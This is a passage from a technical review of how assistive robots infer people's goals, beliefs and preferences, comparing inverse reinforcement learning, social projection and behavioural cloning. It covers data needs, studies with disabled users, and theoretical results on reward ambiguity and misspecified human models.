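| 5 | 59.26% | 61.51% | 37.44% | 38.56% |
| 15 | 67.54% | 66.85% | 58.17% | 51.11% |
| 25 | 69.45% | 67.57% | 57.11% | 51.56% |
| 120 | 71.47% | 70.46% | 59.39% | 55.11% |
| 300 | 72.43% | 71.59% | 61.61% | 63.11% |

Learning about beliefs improved overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, but by up to seven when the target was hidden. An agent that keeps searching with three objects in view must want the fourth, but a reader can infer this only if it has learned something about how the agent's view affects its behaviour.

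With five mazes, the belief task made the reader worse overall, probably because the reader memorised the few belief maps it had seen. Bianco and Ognibene think the extra task helps mainly by keeping the network from overfitting its other tasks. That would explain why the benefit shrinks as the data grows, and why the reader without the belief task did slightly better on hidden targets with 300 mazes.

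The reader did worst when decoys lay on the agent's route to the target. When there was one such decoy and the agent could see the target, the reader trained on 120 mazes was right 56.67% of the time with the belief task and 43.83% without it. With three such decoys and a hidden target, both versions scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In the kitchen, a red mug directly between the gripper and a blue mug would pose the same problem.

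The researchers also checked whether the reader could interpret agents unlike the one that had supplied its training data. They made the agents plan less, so that some took up to four times as long to find the target. With 25 training mazes, the accuracy of the reader with the belief task fell only from 69.45% to 65.83%. This is encouraging, but the slower agents still had the same kind of planner, the same field of view and the same kind of target. A person with a joystick would differ from the robot in many more ways.

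### Letting the copy want something else

Some projection methods don't try to infer goals. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) assumes, for simplicity, that another agent's reward function is approximately the same as the model's own. In August 2026, Kuhn and colleagues proposed using the model's own values only as a first guess. Their method, which they call artificial empathy, starts with the weights of a trained agent's networks and adjusts them to fit another agent's perception, values and expectations about the world.

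An IRL method usually receives a record of what someone did, but artificial empathy receives only observations of the scene. These don't indicate which parts of the scene are agents or what actions they took, so the system has to find the agent as well as interpret it. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that a system can recognise an agent as something whose behaviour it can predict with a variation of its own networks.

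For each observation, the adjusted copy estimates how valuable each possible action would be to the other agent. It converts these values into probabilities P(a_i) and predicts the next state by averaging over the actions:

p*(s_{t+1} | s_t) = Σ_i P(a_i) · q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_i)

Here q is the copy's prediction of what action a_i would lead to. Training then minimises the following loss:

KL[p(s_{t+1} | o_{t+1}) ‖ p*(s_{t+1} | s_t)] + 10 · H(P) + 100 · R_perception + 1000 · R_dynamics + 1000 · R_values

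The first term compares the predicted state with the one the copy infers from the next observation, o_{t+1}. H(P) is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the copy gives several actions similar probabilities, so this term pushes the copy's prediction toward a single action. The R terms measure how far each network's weights have moved from the original agent's.

If someone heads for the red mug when the original agent would not have, the copy could account for this by no longer registering the blue mug or by preferring red. When both explanations fit the observations equally well, the penalties determine which one is chosen.

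In the grid-world test, the copy of the food-collecting agent watched an agent that had learned to go to the lower-left edge, while a decoy wandered at random. After 35 episodes, the copy was far better at reaching the edge than a random walk and nearly as good as the agent it had watched. It had adjusted its values to fit the new goal, and the decoy had not misled it.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only in a small world with one decoy and two agents that had the same structure. Everything in the grid was visible, so the experiment couldn't test whether the method can identify a false belief. They did not include a copy that started from random weights, which would have shown how much the original agent's experience helped. For an assistive robot, telling an agent from a decoy may be easier than interpreting someone with a tremor, whose deliberate and involuntary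 movements come from the same hand.

### How projecting goals becomes inverse planning

The agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* search for each other's goals more directly. Each agent has a policy network that takes in the situation, its own goal and its estimate of the other agent's goal. To infer the other agent's goal, it runs the same network from that agent's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its estimate until the network gives a high probability to what the other agent did.

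In one game, two agents collected coins of three colours. Each agent had a secret colour, and both earned more if they collected only coins of those two colours. Agents that inferred their partner's colour by taking the partner's place scored higher than agents that had learned to predict their partner's next move without inferring a goal. These conditions favoured social projection because the partners had learned the same game by the same method.

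The Bayesian version of this search is:

P(g | a_{1:T}) ∝ P(g) · Π_t π(a_t | b_t, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, b_t is what the person believes at time t, and π is the robot's own policy given that goal and belief. This is the formula for Bayesian IRL, with a goal in place of the reward function, the person's belief in place of the true state, and the robot's policy in place of a rule written by a designer. The robot's policy may follow the Boltzmann rule.

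In the kitchen, the robot can apply this by simulating itself with each goal and each view of the table. As before, suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that the person prefers blue and 0.2 that they have seen both mugs. The person then pushes once towards red.

| Simulated goal | Mugs in view | Chance that the robot would push towards red | Probability before the push | Probability after the push |
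|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Red | Red only | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Blue | Both | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Blue | Red only | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The probability that the person prefers red is now 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34, the same as in the joint inference of beliefs and desires. When a robot simulates itself with each candidate goal and compares the results with the person's actions, it is doing inverse planning with its own planner.

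The same holds when the robot has to infer a series of beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* gives a formula that multiplies the probabilities of the agent's actions, the resulting states and the agent's beliefs at each step. A robot like the one in LEAPT could supply the states from its transition network and the beliefs from its rendering and inference networks. It would also need a policy that accepts different goals, and a prior for how likely each goal is. Its self-model can't provide that prior, because practising a task doesn't teach the robot how often its user wants blue.

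Bianco and Ognibene's reader learns in advance to invert the robot's policy, inferring goals from actions. Suppose the robot practises fetching each mug equally often, and 88 of every 100 runs that begin with a push towards red are runs for the red mug. With enough data, a network trained on the practice runs will give red a probability of 0.88 after such a push. Applying Bayes' rule to the robot's policy gives the same answer. Artificial empathy resembles IRL with a prior centred on the robot's own values. However, it learns how valuable each situation is to the other agent, not the reward behind those values, so its estimates could become outdated if someone rearranged the table.

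In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (2022), the same network plans a robot's movements and infers goals. It infers a goal by searching for the one that best reproduces a sequence of observations. This method could also interpret other agents if the robot could convert what it sees of them into its own point of view, but the experiments did not test this.

Using the robot's own policy can make inference much faster. Bayesian IRL has to plan for every goal on its list, whereas a policy network that takes the goal as an input is trained in advance and can compute the probability of an action under each goal almost immediately. But the robot can consider only goals it has learned to pursue. If it has practised only with mugs and the person steers towards a teaspoon, it will attribute the movement to whichever mug fits best. A designer could add the teaspoon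 to an IRL planner by writing a new reward function, but a robot using its own policy would first have to practise fetching teaspoons.

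## How much data each approach needs, and of what kind

A robot that has to practise fetching teaspoons before it can recognise someone reaching for one needs a lot of data, but none of it has to come from the person. The robot can practise in a simulator all night, whereas a person with paralysis may be exhausted after half an hour of answering questions. A fair comparison of IRL, social projection and behavioural cloning therefore has to count data about the task separately from data about the person. The kind of data also matters, because recordings of someone reaching across an empty table, however many, don't show how they react when the robot's arm gets in their way.

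### Data about the task and data about the person

Developers can collect data about a task once and reuse it for every user. In social projection, most of this data comes from the robot's own practice, which is why Chen and colleagues say MIRROR "front-loads" the learning.

This practice can take a very large number of attempts. In *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input*, Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm controller, ARAS, over 50,000 simulated episodes of one pick-and-place task. ARAS is not a projection method, but it similarly does most of the work in training, before a person uses the robot. It turns three user signals (left, right and neutral) into seven possible arm actions. Synthetic users supplied the signals during training, and when 23 people then used the real arm, they succeeded in 92.88% of their attempts. Training this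 way saved real people a great deal of work, but the synthetic users could only behave in ways that the designers had thought of.

An IRL method can work with much less practice if a designer supplies a model of how actions change the world and a list of features that people might care about. This replaces data with the designer's time and knowledge. If the list has no feature for closeness to a glass of water, the robot can't learn from any amount of data that the person wants to keep away from the glass. Behavioural cloning needs neither practice nor features, so it takes the least preparation for each task, but it usually needs the most data from each person.

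The robot needs data from each new user. MIRROR used little per person, with four recorded rounds in the simple games and six in the fog.

Recordings of a person doing the task alone are the easiest human data to collect. Interactive data, in which the person responds to the robot, is harder to get because the robot has to operate before it has a good model of the person. Data on rare situations is even harder to get. A robot might wait months to see what someone does when a full kettle starts to tip, and staging that repeatedly would be risky.

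| Method | Data per task | Data per person | Kind of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | A model of the world and a list of features, often supplied by a designer | Little, if the features and the assumptions about planning are right | Recordings can be enough, if they show the person trading one feature off against another |
| Social projection | Extensive practice by the robot, usually in a simulator | Little, if the person resembles the robot | Recordings can be enough, if the robot's practice covered similar situations |
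| Behavioural cloning | Almost none | A lot | Recordings of every kind of situation the robot will have to predict, including responses to the robot |

### Why a reference model saves data

People often agree with a robot about what to do but not about how to do it. *Improving through Interaction*, a 2026 paper on learning such preferences, notes that these differences can significantly affect how efficiently people and robots work together. It cites earlier systems that adapted to users in three tasks: eating, reaching for items and handing over objects.

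The following example uses invented numbers. A robot hands people objects at a default speed of 0.30 m/s, and one user would prefer 0.36 m/s, a difference d of 0.06 m/s. Each time the user takes an object, the robot gets an estimate of their preferred speed, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.12 m/s.

If the robot ignores the user and keeps its default, its squared error is d². If it ignores the default and averages n observations, its expected squared error is σ²/n. The default is therefore more accurate as long as

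n < σ² / d²

For this user, σ²/d² is 0.0144 / 0.0036 = 4, so the robot does better using the default until it has more than four observations. For a user who prefers 0.33 m/s, d is only 0.03 m/s, so the default is better until the robot has 16 observations.

The robot can do better by combining the two:

estimate = default + w · (average − default), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here τ is how far users typically are from the default. If τ is 0.06 m/s, w is n / (n + 4), so the robot's estimate moves a fifth of the way from the default to the user's average after one observation and halfway after four. The table gives the typical error, in m/s, for the user who prefers 0.36 m/s.

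| Observations | Default alone | Average alone | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| 16 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 64 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

For this user, the default reduces the robot's error as much as four extra observations would. The robot therefore needs only four observations instead of eight to reach an error of 0.042 m/s, but the default makes almost no difference once the robot has 64.

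A default can also make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a user prefers 0.48 m/s, three times as far from the default as the robot expects. After four observations, the weighted estimate has a typical error of 0.095 m/s, compared with 0.060 m/s for the plain average. Chen and colleagues expect MIRROR to have the same weakness, because a self-model is not a useful reference point for someone drastically different from the robot. In 2022, they were still developing a way to estimate in advance how well the method would suit a given person.

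The robot also needs a value for τ. Practising alone gives it no information about how much people vary, so the value has to come from earlier users' data or a guess by the designer. An IRL method could also use a default other than the robot's own behaviour, by starting from the reward weights of an average person and adjusting them in the same way.

### The Berkeley comparison

The handover example assumes that the robot is estimating the right quantity. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, examined what happens when a robot's assumptions about people are wrong in other ways. ("HRI" stands for human-robot interaction.) Their robot was a simulated car sharing a road with a simulated human driver, and they compared three ways for it to learn:

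- The IRL-based robot assumed that the driver was maximising a weighted sum of features, such as making progress, keeping to the middle of the lane and staying away from other cars. It learned the weights with IRL and used them to predict how the driver would respond to its plans.
- The black-box robot trained a neural network to predict the driver's movements, with no assumption that the driver wanted anything.
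- The model-free robot learned what to do by trial and error and made no predictions about the driver.

In the original experiment, the robot car started behind the driver and had to get past. Its reward weighted progress ten times as heavily as the driver's did, so its best move was to edge over and make the driver give way. The driver behaved exactly as the IRL-based robot assumed and had access to the robot's plan.

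Under these ideal conditions, the IRL-based robot needed the least data and earned the highest reward. A black-box robot that trained only on recordings never learned to pass. One that kept collecting data from its own encounters with the driver performed nearly as well as the IRL-based robot, but needed about 100 times as much data. The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more and still did worse.

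The researchers then changed the driver in seven ways without changing the IRL-based robot's assumptions. They left out the model-free robot because it had performed so much worse, and compared the IRL-based robot with the black-box robot that collected its own data.

| How the driver differed from the IRL assumptions | Which robot did better |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots | IRL |
| Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards the lane | IRL |
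| Dislikes having a car in a blind spot | IRL |
| Accelerates and turns only half as hard | IRL, though both did worse than before |
| Cares more about distance in some directions than in others | Black box, after 900 samples |
| Plans only one step ahead | Black box, after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

The blind spots probably did little harm because the robot was almost never in one while passing. When the driver planned only one step ahead, the IRL-based robot stopped improving after about 250 samples, because no set of weights could make a long-range planner act like a short-sighted one. The black-box robot was still hitting the other car at that point, but it later learned a better way to pass.

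Choudhury and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Even a partly wrong assumption helps when data is scarce, because it stops the model from fitting noise, but it limits the model's accuracy when data is plentiful. The default handover speed involves the same trade-off, but its influence fades as observations accumulate, unlike that of the IRL-based robot's assumption about planning.

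Even so, when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the IRL model did better in every case. This is encouraging for a manufacturer that wants to start each new user with a model of someone else.

### Learning to merge

The researchers later replaced passing with merging in the experiment. The robot now had to move into the driver's lane, ideally in front of the driver, who would slow down to let it in. Both robots began with data from a driver alone on the road.

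The IRL-based robot merged in front from the start. Its list of features included avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake. This success depended as much on what the designer already knew about drivers as on the data. With a different starting point and no recordings of drivers reacting to other cars, it could have failed as the black-box robot did.

The black-box robot's data included no examples of a driver making room for it, so it let the driver pass and merged behind. Because it never tried to merge in front, it never collected data that could change its prediction of the driver's behaviour. More recordings of a car driving past at constant speed didn't help. The black-box robot matched IRL only when the researchers gave it idealised exploration data from a robot that could already predict how the driver would react. Even then it needed about ten times as much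 data as IRL, and no real developer would have data of that kind.

An assistive robot could get stuck in the same way. If it always stops when the person's hand comes near, it will never find out whether the person would have moved aside.

With the altered drivers, the black-box robot this time often caught up with IRL's performance but did not exceed it, even when the IRL assumptions were wrong. This was partly because some of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and partly because the robot's planner looked only a short way ahead.

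One new driver was aggressive and wanted to stay in front of the robot. The IRL model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so merging in front looked worthwhile within the planner's short horizon. An accurate prediction would have made the merge look like a mistake. But merging in front earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction compensated for the planner's short horizon.

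The more accurate prediction would not have been more useful, as in MIRROR's experiments. In another task, the same two errors could make each other worse. The researchers expected black-box models to perform better in general, given enough data of the right kind.

No real person drove in either version of the experiment. *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) did include a user study with real people, based on the cooperative video game Overcooked. Agents that had learned to play with copies of themselves did significantly worse with a model of a human player than agents designed to play with that model. The user study showed the same pattern, though less strongly. This suggests that a robot using social projection cannot treat a person as an unadjusted copy of itself and needs at least some human data. But the study did not compare IRL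 with a black-box model.

### Learning a reward from a few reaches

More recently, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues applied IRL to a small set of recordings of real people in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The recordings came from an existing collection in which seated volunteers, who could bend only the shoulder and elbow, pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures. The researchers chose seven quantities that a person might be trying to keep low, such as energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque, and used IRL to find the weight on each.

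Maximum entropy IRL compares the recorded movements with other possible movements, and a good estimate usually takes a large sample of alternatives. Minimal-observation IRL reduces this burden by changing the weights in small steps:

1. It computes the best movement under the current weights.
2. It compares the costs of that movement with those of the recorded ones, giving an alternative more influence if it looks good under the current weights.
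3. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable.
4. It computes a new movement and accepts the adjustment only if this movement is closer to the recordings. Otherwise it tries a smaller step.

Ten recordings per posture were enough to train the model. With one fixed set of weights, its joint-angle predictions were off by 10.4° on average. Dividing the movement into eight sections with separate weights reduced the training error to 5.6°. This makes sense because people accelerate, travel and slow down during a reach, and may care about different things at each stage. On recordings not used in training, including 20 from another person, the error was around 8°. For an outstretched arm 60 cm long, an 8° error at the shoulder moves the hand by about 8 cm, roughly the width of a mug.

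That study used data from only two people. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues extended it to 15 people and examined how far recordings from different people and postures could be pooled. The errors in the table are averages over the five postures.

| What each set of weights covers | Recordings per set | Recordings in total | Error |
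|---|---|---|---|
| One person in one posture | 3 | 225 | 9.7° |
| One person in all postures | 5 | 75 | 12.5° |
| All people in all postures | 75 | 75 | 12.5° |

An earlier method that kept the weights fixed throughout the movement had an error of 15.7°, so the shared weights reduced the error by about 20%. The paper gives a reduction of 27.65%, but this is based on an overall error of 11.17°, which doesn't match the paper's results for the individual postures.

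The shared weights did as well as weights learned from five recordings of each person. A robot might therefore reach this accuracy without any recordings from a new user, using a reference model built from other people's data. However, the researchers tested the shared weights on the same 15 people whose recordings they had pooled. Someone with a weak shoulder may also balance effort against smoothness quite differently, and many users of assistive arms cannot make these reaches at all.

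### Why data from disabled users is scarce

Volunteers can produce a lot of data when the task is easy for them. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, 12 people moved a cursor with a game controller and produced 4,320 recordings, or 360 each. Studies with disabled users are usually far smaller.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured how tiring it is to give such data. They recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to say how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. In one method, participants repeatedly chose between two robot behaviours shown on video. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and by then participants had completed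 about 41. At that pace, the full set would take almost two hours.

The comparisons caused severe fatigue, and one participant was still tired when starting the next method. Participants took just over four minutes on average to complete a questionnaire, and just over six to give feedback in their own words, which a language model then turned into rules for the robot. Both methods were much less tiring, but Shankar and colleagues couldn't compare the accuracy of the resulting robot behaviour because nobody had finished the comparisons.

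Recruiting participants is also difficult, because few people have a given disability and those who do can differ widely in their abilities. Shankar and colleagues found their participants through a registry, and all ten could speak or type. People who cannot do either may need a robot even more, but they are harder to include.

Session time limits what researchers can try even when people are willing to take part. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) reports an experiment with five stroke survivors who could close their affected hand but not fully open it without help. The experiment tested a method for learning what they intended to do. The method could in principle run for many rounds, but each person came for a single session, which left time for only two.

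Data can also go out of date quickly. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, spent 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with no clinically detectable movement or feeling below his spinal injury. He wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm, which picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists. Software translated the signals into commands for a mobile robot.

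The researchers typically had to retrain the software twice a day, mostly because a sleeve had shifted or the contact between skin and electrodes had changed. One day, after a night without sleep, the man seemed to miss several of the cues to make a gesture. He also improved with practice. During the second week, the time he needed to fetch a cup and drink from it without automatic help fell by about 33 seconds a day. A model of how he steered the robot on the first day of that week would have poorly predicted how he steered it on the last.

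Some researchers collect demonstrations from carers instead. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), care providers teach tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits, and choose the tasks themselves on the last one. The person who needs help doesn't have to give demonstrations, but the robot learns how the carer thinks the task should be done. For example, a carer in a hurry may hand over a mug faster than the person would like.

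Each command also tends to contain less information when a person's movement is limited. Rabiee and colleagues point out that many people with severe impairments can give only simple commands, such as left or right from switches around the head. In the earlier joystick example, an unsteady user needed eight pushes to give the robot as much information as a steadier user gave with two. People who find each push most tiring may therefore need to push more times than other users.

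This seems to favour methods that start from a reference model, as long as the user doesn't also differ more from that model. If an unsteady hand doubles the noise in the handover example to 0.24 m/s and d stays the same, the default is worth 16 observations instead of four. But a user with a severe impairment may also differ more from the robot or the average person. If d doubles along with σ, the default is again worth only four observations, each noisier than before.

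## How inverse reinforcement learning misreads people

Inverse reinforcement learning can misread what a person wants because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, or because its model of people is wrong about how they choose and what they are able to do. More data makes the robot more confident in its conclusions, even when they are wrong.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls IRL ill-posed because several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the person does is optimal.

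Rewards that look very different can also be equivalent. Suppose a person steers the arm to a mug, grasps it and drinks, and that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10% (a discount rate of 0.9). Here are two rewards that would explain this:

| What happens | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| The arm grasps the mug | 0 | 90 |
| The arm holds the mug for another step | 0 | −10 |
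| The arm puts the mug back | 0 | −100 |
| The person drinks | 10 | −90 |

Rewards A and B rank every course of action in the same order, even though someone with reward B seems to love grasping mugs and hate drinking from them. Grasping the mug and then drinking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under reward A and 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9 under reward B. If the arm holds the mug for one extra step before drinking, both totals fall to 8.1. If it puts the mug straight back, both are 0. The robot therefore can't tell the two rewards apart by watching the person do this task for longer.

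Reward B comes from reward A by *potential shaping*:

R_B(s, a, s′) = R_A(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 100 while the arm is holding the mug and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same.

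The ambiguity does no harm as long as the robot plans with the same discount rate. If it plans with 0.88 instead, holding the mug forever is worth −10 / 0.12 = −83 under reward B, which is better than the −90 for letting the person drink, so the robot would grasp the mug and never hand it over. A designer might therefore see the robot predict the person perfectly and notice no problem until it behaves oddly in slightly different conditions.

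One way to address this is to observe the person in a sufficiently different environment, as Cao and colleagues proposed. Another is to fix part of the reward in advance. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 result that the reward becomes unique if the designer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, if the designer knows that leaving the joystick alone always has a reward of 0, they can rule out reward B, which gives −10 for holding the mug still.

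People's mistakes can also help the robot infer what they want. If someone always heads for the red mug, the robot can't tell whether they like it slightly better or much better. Under Boltzmann rationality, the share of pushes that go the wrong way shows how much the choice matters to them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell what they want, but only if the observer knows they are optimistic.

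### Preference or bias?

The robot usually doesn't know what kinds of mistakes a person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether it could work out the person's mistakes and preferences together. They use the word *planner* for everything that turns a person's wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases. Each row of this table explains a person's pushes towards the red mug equally well:

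| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| The red mug | Does what will get it |
| The blue mug | Always does the opposite of what would get it |
| Nothing | Makes these pushes whatever they want |
| To make exactly these pushes | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

Any reward can fit any behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the robot can extend each explanation to cover whatever the person does next. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a robot has to choose between a belief and a desire to explain behaviour, or between MIRROR's perceptual and policy implants.

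Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and those in the last two rows of the table contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. An explanation in which the person does the opposite of what they want is about as simple as one in which they act sensibly, since its program needs only two extra minus signs.

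A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

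If a robot assumes nothing about how rational a person is, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour that cannot be learned from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

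An assistive robot can easily rule out the strangest explanations of a person's behavior, such as that they always act against their own wishes, because nobody does that, but ordinary explanations are harder to rule out. Someone may take the red mug every morning because they like it, because it is a habit, or because reaching further is tiring. If the robot wrongly infers that they like it, it may only find out when they complain about always getting the red mug.

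### Testing weaker assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few weak assumptions would be enough to learn people's biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a robot that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

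The researchers wanted the robot to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out someone who always does the opposite of what they want, so they added one of two further assumptions: that the robot knows the reward in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

In the tests, simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One kind planned optimally, and the others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about the risk of slipping. Each kind had versions with and without random errors, making twelve in total. A neural network learned to plan as these people did, and the researchers then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce their behaviour. The score is the percentage of the available reward that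 a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Weak assumptions therefore worked fairly well, but without the assumption that people are nearly optimal, the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic, because the network could only approximate planning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. They concluded that the approximation reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

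That conclusion depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner scored only 8.7% with demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann rule, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of demonstrator, below both of the successful learning methods. An unsteady joystick user is more like the noisy demonstrators than the optimal one.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The robot received complete policies for 8,000 tasks, far more than any user could demonstrate. A real person's way of planning may also change over time, as when a new user is learning to operate a robot arm. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for correcting human biases assume a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning.

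Checking the robot's predictions would not have revealed the worst failure. The method that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting what people would do in new grids. For optimal demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. It had found a reward and a planner that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless by itself.

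### When a small error in the human model is harmless

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two ways for a model to be wrong. In statistical misspecification, the functions are too limited to represent the right answer. A larger neural network might fix this. In behavioural misspecification, the person doesn't make decisions the way the method assumes. The method can still find a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's.

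No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. In their notation, π* is the person's real policy, π̃ is the policy the robot assumes, θ* is the set of numbers that defines the person's real reward, and θ̃ is the robot's estimate of θ*.

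The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed. Take any assumed model, any set of recordings and any small number ε. There is then a possible person whose policy differs from the model by a KL divergence of less than ε in every state and for every reward, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ · sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The right-hand side is half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards. Suppose a user can set the arm's speed from 0 to 1, and the robot infers from a single recording, at speed 1, that the user likes speed. But the user might like slow movement and have a strong, irrational attraction to a tiny range of speeds around 1. Because the range is tiny, the user's policy is almost the same as the robot's model of it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the irrational attraction has to coincide exactly with the recorded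 actions.

The encouraging theorem requires both policies to be *strongly log-concave*. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises can't become more attractive again later. If making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less often, for example, making it more rewarding still can't bring them back to vanilla. Under this condition, and if only one reward fits the behaviour best,

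E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The left-hand side is the average squared error over possible sets of recordings. The right-hand side averages the divergence over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

The limit can still be too high to be useful. Suppose someone values the red mug 2 units more than the blue one and has β = 0.25, so 62% of their pushes go towards red. A robot that assumes β = 1 will estimate this difference as 0.5 after many pushes, a squared error of 2.25. If the difference could be anything from −2 to 2, c is about 0.015 and the divergence is 0.22, which gives a limit of about 30, even though the squared error can't exceed 16.

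Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues built a nine-square grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Their experiments were more encouraging than these examples. In three small grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a riskier route to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others undervalued later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as these biases increased. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

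The researchers also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the "real" person. They then moved the robot's model step by step from a nearly optimal player towards this policy, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. Each step mixed in more of the correct answer, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. A designer who adds one bias to a model and leaves out another may not bring it closer to the real person. The robot also had to infer only one number, so rewards like A and B in the earlier table could not arise.

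### When a small error is very harmful

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its parameters a lot without changing which actions are best. A very slight preference for red is numerically close to a very slight preference for blue, even though they call for opposite actions.

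They use a distance called STARC, which removes differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are unrelated. Using this measure, Skalse and Abate proved that:

- For any continuous human model, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the reward.
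- If the robot assumes a slightly wrong discount rate, the distance can be close to 0.5 or more, however small the mistake.
- The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.
- A wrong value of β does no harm.

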